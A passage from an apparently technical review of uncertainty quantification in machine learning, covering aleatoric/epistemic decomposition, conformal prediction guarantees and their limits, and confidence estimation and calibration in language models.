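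Their doubts about adding the two parts are more serious. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should ideally both be at their maximum. If both have a maximum of 1 bit, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even if the outcome is random. The average entropy is also only an estimate of the noise, and it depends on what the model has learned so far.

Wimmer and colleagues found this dependence when they trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of the images in two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The noise in the images was the same throughout, but in three of the four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depended on the method. When networks trained on rectangles were shown irregular polygons, almost all the extra uncertainty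 was epistemic under the Laplace approximation, while both parts rose under the ensemble.

### Several quantities under one name

Some of the difficulty comes from using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two things. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) found that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the test data, the average entropy of a model's members, and the entropy its predictions would still have after training on unlimited data.

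Uncertainty that isn't due to chance can remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the probability of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster whose model ignores yesterday's weather will settle near 50%, which is 1 bit of entropy, however many days they observe. A forecaster who takes yesterday's weather into account faces only 0.72 bits. The extra 0.28 bits come from what the first model leaves out, not from chance.

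"Epistemic uncertainty" can also mean several things, including the entropy of the parameters, the mutual information, or the fall in a prediction's entropy after unlimited data. A network can have very uncertain weights and still make a definite prediction, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Mutual information estimates the long-run fall in entropy, but Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the estimate can be poor when data are scarce, even for simple models with exact Bayesian updating.

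### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision that the prediction is for. Let p be the model's beliefs about an unknown outcome z, and let the loss say how bad it is to take action a when the outcome is z. The uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

uncertainty(p) = the smallest expected value, over all actions a, of loss(a, z) when z follows p

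This definition, which they take from older work in decision theory, gives the two most familiar measures as special cases:

- If the action is a single guess and the loss is squared error, the expected loss of guessing a is the variance of z plus (a − mean)². The best guess is the mean, and the loss that remains is the variance.
- If the action is to report a whole distribution and the loss is the log score, the expected loss is the entropy of p plus the divergence between p and the report. The best report is p itself, and the loss that remains is the entropy.

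The definition also explains why variance and entropy ranked the trick die and the fair die differently, since each corresponds to a different decision. Neither may suit a clinic that counts a missed cancer as ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If p is the probability of malignancy, the expected loss is 10p for skipping the biopsy and 1 − p for doing it. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/11, so for this clinic the most uncertain lesion has about a 9% chance of being malignant, rather than 50%.

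Reducible uncertainty is the amount by which this expected loss should fall once new data arrive. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and how the data will be collected. The collection method matters because a thousand photographs of common lesions may improve the model less than fifty of a rare type. The definition works for any learning method, whereas the entropy formula needs several ensemble members. But the future data aren't available, so in practice the model has to simulate them, which a poor model will do badly.

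The proposal replaces an arbitrary choice of measure with a choice of loss, which is an improvement when the user knows the losses, but the model's probabilities can still be wrong. Model B assigns a 1% risk to lesions of which 5% are malignant, so the entropy of its prediction is 0.08 bits, while the observed frequency gives 0.29 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that uncertainty alone can't show whether to trust a model, and that someone has to check the model against outside data.

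### A test of whether the estimates separate

These arguments don't settle whether the two estimates differ enough in practice to be useful. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet, with up to 14 ways of turning each method's output into a number. On ImageNet, they added each method to the same pretrained network and trained it for 50 passes through the data, with five random seeds.

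Each kind of uncertainty needed a separate test. The test for aleatoric uncertainty compared the estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. The test for epistemic uncertainty checked whether the estimates were higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. Other tasks tested whether the estimates could pick out wrong answers, whether the probabilities were calibrated, and how accurate the model was when it withheld its least certain answers.

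The two parts of the entropy formula were nearly interchangeable on ImageNet, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99 across all 12 methods that produce a distribution over probabilities. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 12 methods had correlations of at least 0.93. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues put the correlation from this cause at no more than 0.45. Abe and colleagues had similarly found that disagreement among the members of an ensemble added hardly any information about a shift beyond the members' average uncertainty.

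Softmax may account for some of the rest. Suppose two networks' raw scores for a class, relative to the other class, differ by 1. If the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, with an average entropy of 0.96 bits and mutual information of 0.044 bits. If the scores are 3.5 and 4.5, the probabilities are 97% and 99%, the average entropy falls to 0.14 bits, and the mutual information falls to 0.003 bits. Both parts shrink as the networks become more confident, even though their raw scores still differ by the same amount.

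No estimator was best at everything:

| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching human disagreement | Nearly all methods had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 |
| Detecting corrupted images | The Mahalanobis method, which measures distance from the training data inside the network, did best |
| Picking out wrong answers | Most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network, while two evidential methods did better |
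| Calibration | Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation improved greatly on an ordinary network |

The Mahalanobis method succeeded because it was fitted on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength up. But its scores did not correlate with human disagreement, and when Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with an ordinary network's uncertainty, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. They think such pairs of specialised estimators are more promising than splitting one estimate in two.

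The tests are imperfect. A blurred photograph is unfamiliar, but it also contains less information, so a good aleatoric estimate should also be higher for it. Annotators may disagree because an image is ambiguous or because some of them don't know the difference between two breeds of dog. Still, these problems don't explain correlations as high as 0.99 between the estimates.

The results also varied with the data, and on nine of the 13 tasks a method's rank on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted its rank on ImageNet. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of a driving scene, and also found that how well the uncertainty estimates worked depended heavily on the dataset and the network design. For some tasks, an ordinary single network was good enough.

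### Teaching a network to report its own ignorance

Evidential deep learning tries to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network, run once per prediction. For two classes, such as benign and malignant, the network outputs two positive numbers that act like counts of cases in each class. Outputs of 2 and 2 mean a probability of about 50% with little evidence behind it, while outputs of 200 and 200 mean about 50% with a lot of evidence.

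Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, identified a basic problem with training such a network. The labels contain information about how often lesions are malignant, but nothing in the data shows how uncertain the network ought to be about that frequency. Several methods average an ordinary score over the network's distribution. If the distribution has mean m and variance v, and y is the outcome, the average Brier score is

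(m − y)² + v.

Any spread makes the score worse, so training pushes v towards zero. The distribution with the best score puts all its weight on exactly 10%, whether the network has seen ten lesions, one of them malignant, or 1,000 lesions, 100 of them malignant. The network therefore learns to indicate complete certainty about the malignancy rate, regardless of how much data it has.

A common remedy is to add a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution, but then the size of the penalty determines the uncertainty. Suppose training minimises the average log score plus 0.1 times the divergence from a flat distribution. The result is what Bayes' rule would give after ten lesions, even if the clinic has seen 1,000, so the reported uncertainty never shrinks as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues note that most methods have a similar setting that directly affects the amount of epistemic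 uncertainty, which makes the amount largely arbitrary. In 2024 Jürgens and colleagues extended the criticism to predictions of numbers and counts and argued that evidential estimates have a relative rather than an absolute meaning.

A relative estimate can still be useful for ranking predictions, which is consistent with the evidential methods' good AUROC in the benchmark. But the evidential networks were less accurate, and they lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods. The results of Grefsrud and colleagues also count against using evidential estimates to flag unfamiliar inputs.

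### Sets of probabilities

Some researchers think a single distribution should not be used to represent ignorance. With a flat prior, a clinic that knows nothing about its lesions forecasts a 50% chance of malignancy, the same as a clinic that has established that half its lesions are malignant. An alternative is to report a set of probabilities, called a credal set, such as "between 10% and 50%". A random-set model produces such an interval by assigning weight to both single classes and groups of classes. If it puts 0.1 on "malignant", 0.5 on "benign" and 0.4 on "one or the other", the probability of malignancy is between 10% and 50%.

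*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach. It argues that Bayesian methods have to spread belief over individual outcomes even when the evidence doesn't favour any of them, and that averaging over models then hides the difference between weak evidence and none. For example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 for a standard pack, but an unknown pack may have cards missing or duplicated.

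Bayesians reply that the full posterior distinguishes these cases, even if its average doesn't. A clinic with a flat prior and a clinic with 1,000 lesions have very different posteriors. Manchingal and colleagues fairly object that the prior is arbitrary when data are scarce. A prior that is flat over the malignancy rate isn't flat over its log-odds, so what counts as "no information" depends on the scale. But they are wrong to make this objection to Jeffreys's prior, which was designed to be independent of the scale.

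In their main experimental comparison, on CIFAR-10, four methods based on sets or intervals detected unfamiliar images better than four others, including deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, and had a better combination of accuracy and ECE. This is encouraging but not independent evidence, because Manchingal co-wrote the papers on three of the four better-performing methods, according to the publication list in her thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025). The benchmark results also suggest that rankings on CIFAR-10 may not hold on larger datasets.

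Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that most of these methods don't guarantee how often their sets contain the truth, that there is no accepted metric for comparing them with other methods, and that nobody knows whether they will scale to the largest models. Sets also have the problem that Bengs and colleagues found, since the data have no labels for how wide the interval should be. A clinic deciding whether to do a biopsy also needs a rule for acting on "10% to 50%". The usual way to get a single number is to take the centre of the set, 30%, which discards the width.

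### Adding the error that all the members share

None of the measures based on disagreement can detect a mistake that every member makes. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, propose a formula that includes it. Ordinary evaluation draws outcomes from reality and scores the probabilities that the model gave them. They do the reverse, drawing outcomes from the model and scoring the true probabilities, so the penalty is large when the model expects things that rarely happen. With the log score, the average penalty is

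bias + mutual information + average entropy,

where the bias is the divergence of the averaged prediction from the true probabilities. The last two terms are the standard epistemic and aleatoric measures.

Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a lesion a 60% chance of being malignant, as Model B does, and the true chance is 30%. The average entropy is 0.97 bits and the mutual information is zero, so the usual formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, even though the bias is 0.28 bits.

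Other scores lead to other measures. With squared error, for example, the last two terms match the two parts of Abe and colleagues' split, apart from a factor of two. Alamri and colleagues derive many published measures this way and argue that researchers shouldn't treat them as rival definitions, because each follows from a choice of score.

The label "epistemic" also depends on how the models will be used. If a clinic will pick one of ten networks and use it alone, the networks' disagreement is uncertainty about which one it will get. If the clinic always uses the average of all ten, the same disagreement, with the same numerical value, becomes part of the average's entropy, which would normally count as aleatoric.

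The proposal explains why so many measures exist and shows that adding the aleatoric and epistemic parts leaves something out, but it doesn't make the parts easier to separate. The mutual information and average entropy have the same values as before, so they remain just as correlated on ImageNet, and the clinic with no data still gets only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The choice of score is also less justified than in the decision-based approach, because no user suffers a loss on outcomes drawn from the model.

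The bias is the most useful addition, but calculating it requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for any real lesion. Alamri and colleagues accept this and treat the bias as a check against reality rather than a kind of uncertainty. They report that two other groups in 2026, Jimenez and colleagues and Wizgall and colleagues, count it as part of epistemic uncertainty because a better model could reduce it. Both groups found that existing estimates mostly track the disagreement between models and respond only weakly to the bias. However it is classified, a user can estimate the bias only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

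## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues have developed since the late 1990s, turns a model's predictions into sets of outcomes with a guaranteed error rate α, which the user chooses. If α is 10%, the sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. Credal sets usually lack such a guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and it doesn't require a prior.

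### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It has four steps:

1. Train a model, and hold out n labelled cases that play no part in the training.
2. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case, and calculate it for the true answer to each held-out case. For a classifier, the score is often 1 minus the softmax probability of the true class.
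3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 held-out lesions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set for a new lesion then contains every diagnosis with a softmax probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 70% to a mole, 20% to melanoma and 10% to a wart, the set is {mole, melanoma}. If it gives 96% to a mole, the set is {mole}.

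This works because of how the new lesion ranks when all 100 lesions are ordered by the score of their true diagnosis. If the lesions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to take each rank, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, its score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99, and the set contains the true diagnosis. Ties between scores can only raise the chance of this. Random draws from one population are exchangeable. Training the model on the held-out lesions would break the argument, because their scores would tend to be lower than a new lesion's.

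The proof works for a model of any quality, but the model's quality affects how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise. Each set would then be a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. The choice of score also affects how useful the sets are. For house prices, the absolute error gives every house an interval of the same width. Dividing the error by the model's estimated standard deviation gives wider intervals to houses whose prices are harder to predict.

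### Coverage averaged over patients

The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new case, Y its true outcome and C(X) the set. The probability is an average over new cases and over the calibration samples (the held-out cases) that the user might have drawn. Statisticians call this marginal coverage.

The average can be 90% even when results differ greatly between groups of patients. For example, if the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 45% of the rest, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

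Model A, the calibrated skin model, gives a more extreme example. Suppose a clinic wants 85% coverage and has a large calibration sample. Benign lesions score 0.05 in the larger group and 0.30 in the smaller one, and 90% of all lesions are benign, so the threshold is 0.30. Every prediction set is then {benign}. The sets contain the true label for 90% of all lesions, above the 85% target, but for none of the malignant ones.

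### Coverage with one calibration sample

A clinic normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every patient, so it needs to know the coverage its own calibration sample gives. For continuous scores, this coverage follows a beta distribution, and *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the formula. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration samples give coverage below 85%.

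The problem is much worse with small samples. With ten cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% if all ten come from the lowest 85% of the population's scores. The probability of this is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues found almost the same figure, 19%, when they classified images of colon tissue (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025). With 200 calibration images, the problem disappeared. They warn that clinicians who hear that the guarantee holds for samples of any size may feel safer than they should.

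Duchi (2025) partly answers this criticism in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, proving that split conformal methods come close to the desired coverage with high probability for a given calibration sample. The sample must still be large enough, and a clinic aiming for 90% coverage needs about 900 cases to bring the standard deviation of its coverage down to 1 percentage point.

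*What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* (Cherian, 2024) responds to criticism from Ben Recht by arguing that the "+1" in step 3 changes little, although it makes the guarantee exact for small samples. With 100 cases, it raises average coverage from 89.1% to 90.1%, while chance variation between samples is about three times as large as that increase. Cherian thinks the method's value comes from holding out data and choosing a good score.

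### Why coverage can't be guaranteed for each patient

A patient would prefer a guarantee that applies to people exactly like them:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this property, called conditional coverage, for every possible distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for numerical outcomes, such as a fall in blood pressure. If the patients' features vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient. This is because no earlier patient had exactly the same features, so the data can't rule out that people with those features respond quite differently.

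A useless method can satisfy the condition. If it outputs the set of all possible numbers with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, each patient has exactly 90% coverage, but the sets contain no information about the patient.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker condition would help. Suppose a clinic wants 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of its patients, however anyone defines the subgroup. A crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses (0.5% of patients) fell in a subgroup with a tenth of the patients, they would be only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. For subgroups as small as 1% of patients, the intervals would have to be 78%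 wider than 95% intervals.

These results don't rule out conditional coverage under further assumptions. For example, some methods approach it as the data grow if outcomes change smoothly with the patients' features.

### Guarantees for groups and after a shift

If the clinic names the groups in advance, it can calculate a separate threshold for each and guarantee 90% coverage in every group. This would correct the undercoverage in the 95% and 45% example if the clinic had identified the right group. Each group needs its own calibration cases, and the prediction sets for the harder group usually become larger.

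The same method can group lesions by their true label. For Model A with a target of 85%, this puts "malignant" in every set, because 40% of malignant lesions are in the group that the model gives a 5% risk. The benign threshold stays at 0.30, so every set also contains "benign". Coverage is then 100% for both labels, but the clinic learns nothing about any lesion from its set.

Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a threshold for each group and giving a patient the largest threshold among the groups they belong to. As with multicalibration, the collection of groups has to be simple enough for the amount of data. Suppose it contains every "ball" of patients with similar measurements. With 1,000 labelled patients and at least 2,001 continuous measurements for each, no method can do better than the crude solution. (This version of the result requires coverage for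 all exchangeable data, which is slightly stricter than for independent draws.)

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in the mix of patients by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population. It requires that outcomes for any given type of patient stay the same and that someone knows or estimates how the mix changed. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If older patients are 10% of the calibration sample but 50% of the new population, 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones by a standard formula. Other methods adjust the threshold after each observed miss, so they need prompt feedback.

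In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) show how coverage can fail without a suitable correction. They studied CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of models that match images to text labels. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the models on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Overall coverage fell only to about 86%, but it was below 70% for 10–12% of classes and zero for the worst classes. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would put almost no class below 70%.

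The sets failed most often when the model's first choice was wrong, which is when a user who doubted the model would need them. They contained the true class 65–75% of the time in those cases, compared with 97–99% when the first choice was right. Fitting a separate threshold for each class on photographs didn't help with the sketches. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% increased CLIP's coverage of its worst class to only 31%, even though the sets then contained 453 classes on average. Using labelled sketches of every class raised worst-class coverage to about 75%, but a user with those labels could also have seen the problem directly.

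### Comparison with calibration and Bayesian prediction

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | New cases resemble those used to check the probabilities | Of the cases given 30%, about 30% occur |
| Bayesian 90% prediction set | The model and prior are right | Given the data and this patient's features, the outcome is in the set with probability 90% |
| Conformal 90% prediction set | Calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable | The set contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, averaged over patients and calibration samples |

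Calibration applies separately to each stated probability, whereas conformal coverage is a single average over all cases. Model A's conformal set is {benign} for every lesion, although that answer is wrong for 5% of one group and 30% of the other. Its calibrated probabilities reflect this difference between the groups.

A Bayesian prediction set does apply to the individual patient. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the set depends on assumptions about how the data arise. If those assumptions are wrong, the set can fail badly. One example is the clinic whose prior excludes malignancy rates above 40% when the true rate is 60%. After 1,000 lesions, its 90% interval for the number of malignant lesions in the next 100 is about 32 to 48, which contains the actual number only about 1% of the time.

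Conformal prediction could correct the coverage. If the clinic kept the prediction of 40 and measured its error on many earlier batches of 100 lesions, its interval would be about 14 to 66, with 90% coverage. The correct model would give an interval of about 52 to 68, so the bad model would still make the clinic's interval wider than necessary.

*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) combines the two approaches more systematically by constructing conformal intervals from samples of any Bayesian model's posterior. The prior and model affect the width of the intervals, but marginal coverage depends only on exchangeability, apart from computational error.

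### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives the conformal threshold from a Bayesian argument. Quadrature means estimating the area under a curve from its height at a few points. Here the curve shows the losses of all future cases, sorted from lowest to highest, and the area under it is the average loss. For prediction sets, the loss is 1 if the set leaves out the true answer and 0 if it doesn't.

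1. The calibration cases give the height of the curve at n points, but not how far along the curve each point lies.
2. For independent draws from a continuous distribution, the gaps between these positions follow a known distribution (a uniform Dirichlet distribution), whatever the data are like.
3. To avoid choosing a prior for the curve, assume the worst. Between two points, use the height of the higher one, and after the last point, use the largest possible loss.
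4. Combining the heights with the random gaps gives a probability distribution for an upper bound on the average loss.

With 99 cases and the 90th smallest score as the threshold, the mean of this distribution is 10%. Conformal prediction therefore chooses a threshold by the mean of the bound and ignores its spread. In this example, the bound has a 46% probability of exceeding 10%. Snell and Griffiths instead require a 95% probability that the bound is within the target. The clinic would then have to use the 95th smallest score, which reduces the probability of exceeding 10% to 2.5% but makes the prediction sets larger.

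They compared their rule with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other losses. One test used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each show several objects, and measured loss as the share of objects left out of the set. With 1,000 calibration photographs, the loss exceeded the target in 44% of trials under conformal risk control and 5% under their rule. Their rule's sets were only slightly larger, averaging 3.04 labels instead of 2.93. Conformal risk control aims to meet its target on average, so its loss will often be slightly above the target. In a simulation with ten calibration cases, the loss exceeded the target in 21% of trials under conformal risk control and 0.1% under the new rule, which was therefore far more conservative than its 5% limit required.

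The result is Bayesian because it gives a probability for the loss rate based on one particular calibration sample. That rate is an average over future patients rather than a figure for any one of them. The result also requires independent draws from an unchanged population and a known maximum loss.

### Whether coverage is a safety guarantee

"Safety guarantee" is a misleading name for conformal coverage, even when all the assumptions hold. At α = 0.1, up to 100 of every 1,000 sets may miss the true label on average, and a missed melanoma counts the same as a missed wart. Conformal risk control can come closer to safety by limiting a loss that reflects harm, such as the share of malignant lesions that the sets leave out. But that limit would still hold only on average, and the harm also depends on what doctors do with the sets.

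Sharma and Dutta conclude that marginal coverage measures average reliability and doesn't guarantee safety for the worst classes. By "safety" they mean only adequate coverage of each class, not the absence of harm. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), which develops a version of conformal prediction that needs no held-out data, warns that marginal coverage doesn't imply coverage for subgroups and may fail under distribution shift. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) points out that sets could reach 90% coverage by succeeding on easy cases while being useless to clinicians on hard ones. It proposes sets that adapt to the classifier's confidence and to how highly the classifier ranks the true answer, which gives approximate coverage across easy and hard cases.

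Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They also recommend telling users that the guarantee depends on how well the calibration data represent the cases the model will be used on. They think the sets can still be useful when the guarantee fails, because a larger set may indicate a harder case. That requires the score to rank cases well, which the coverage theorem doesn't guarantee.

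## Uncertainty estimates for language models

An image classifier gives a probability to each class in a fixed list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Each of these is the probability that a particular token comes next, not the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model gives seven wordings of "Canberra" a probability of 10% each and two wordings of "Sydney" 15% each. The most probable wordings are the two for "Sydney", even though those for "Canberra" total 70%. The entropy over the nine wordings is 3.15 bits, but over the two meanings it is 0.88 bits. The difference is uncertainty about phrasing, which doesn't matter to the person asking.

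Answer length causes another problem, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token answer with 90% for each token has a probability of 12%, while a two-token answer with 80% for each has 64%. Many methods therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for the long answer and 0.8 for the short one, so the long answer now ranks higher. Neither measure detects a misconception that has a high probability because it is common in the training text.

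In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave their answers matched how often those answers were right. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no", and they then tried to improve the match by training the models further and by adjusting the probabilities afterwards.

### Asking the model and reading its activations

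Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), tested a method called P(True). The model answers a question and then receives a prompt containing the question, its answer and a query such as "Is the proposed answer true?". The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the token "True". The researchers found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. P(True) worked better when the prompt also included other answers sampled from the model.

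Researchers trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before writing any answer. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the network's internal activations and predicts what share of the model's sampled answers would be right. It did well on questions like those in its training set but was less well calibrated on new kinds of question.

P(True) comes from the same network that produced the answer, so a misconception can affect both the answer and the uncertainty estimate. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) compared P(True) with other estimates on four models. P(True) lost its advantage on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. The best estimate there combined two measures and had an AUROC of only 0.63 for detecting errors.

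Stated confidence is simpler, because the user asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". It works even when the company selling access to a model doesn't reveal its token probabilities or activations, which is often the case. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, proposes another method for such models, training a separate, smaller model to predict confidence from the text of the question and the answer.

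| Estimate | What it requires | Extra work per question | Needs marked answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None | No |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short prompt | No |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words | No |
| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none | Yes |
| Separate model | Text only | One run of the smaller model | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and ideally token probabilities | About ten answers, compared in pairs | No |

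### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how far a model's answers differ in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, say ten.
2. Use a second language model to check each pair of answers. If each answer implies the other, put them in the same group.
3. Calculate each group's share of the probability, or simply its share of the ten answers.
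4. Take the entropy of these shares.

If seven of the ten answers mean "Canberra" and three mean "Sydney", the semantic entropy is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits.

If all ten answers mean "Sydney", the entropy is 0 bits, the lowest possible value, even though every answer is wrong. The entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, not for each answer, so with the 7 to 3 split, a user who receives "Sydney" sees the same 0.88 bits as one who receives "Canberra".

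In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over strings and 0.70 for P(True). They claimed only that it detects arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one sample to the next. They said it doesn't detect errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data were wrong.

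Related methods compare the answers without forming explicit groups. One, EigV, builds a network of similarities between the answers and uses its eigenvalues to estimate the number of distinct meanings. If ten answers fall into two clear-cut groups, EigV gives a score of 2 whether the split is 7 to 3 or 9 to 1. Semantic entropy gives 0.88 bits for the first split and 0.47 for the second, so the two methods can rank questions differently even when they distinguish the same groups.

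*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. EigV and Deg, a similar method based on average agreement, did best overall, but results depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. Larger models received lower uncertainty estimates. This doesn't show that their estimates were better, because a model that repeats its errors more consistently would also get lower estimates.

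### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that post-training worsened calibration on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The ECE rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 for the post-trained model.

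Even so, a post-trained model can be better calibrated than its predecessor. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways, since the model only gives a probability for each letter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests free-text answers by grouping samples by meaning, so a 7 to 3 split counts as 70% confidence in the majority answer. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, even those with no more than a billion weights, and size made no significant difference. Kadavath and colleagues found a different result for size, but they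 used different tests.

The paper also compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version further trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of answers people prefer. The paper attributes the difference to the training losses. The first two versions minimised the log score, a proper scoring rule, while preference optimisation doesn't use a proper loss.

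Written reasoning can also break calibration. According to the paper, a model can be calibrated only if its activations determine its distribution over answers before it starts writing. A model that has to work through a problem to reach an answer doesn't have this distribution at the start.

Some of the calibration lost in post-training can be recovered. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting a single temperature parameter corrected most of the miscalibration of a model trained on human preferences. As with image models, the adjustment changes the overall level of confidence but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

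### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models often give a confident false answer instead of "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of their explanation concerns base models. Suppose someone uses a model to sort statements into true and false, with half of the statements true and the other half random errors, and counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

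error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − (true statements / false statements) − δ.

For birthdays that never appear in the training data, the model can't sort true from false better than chance, so its sorting error is 50%. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the next term is 0.003. The model's error rate on these birthdays is therefore nearly 100% unless δ is large.

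The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It compares the probability that the model assigns to the statements it rates as likely with the share of the training text that those statements make up. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ because that sentence makes up only a small part of the text. A related result applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Both results assume training data without errors.

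Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. A guess made with confidence p has an expected score of p, while declining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy even at 1% confidence.

Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs c points. The expected score from answering is

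p − c(1 − p),

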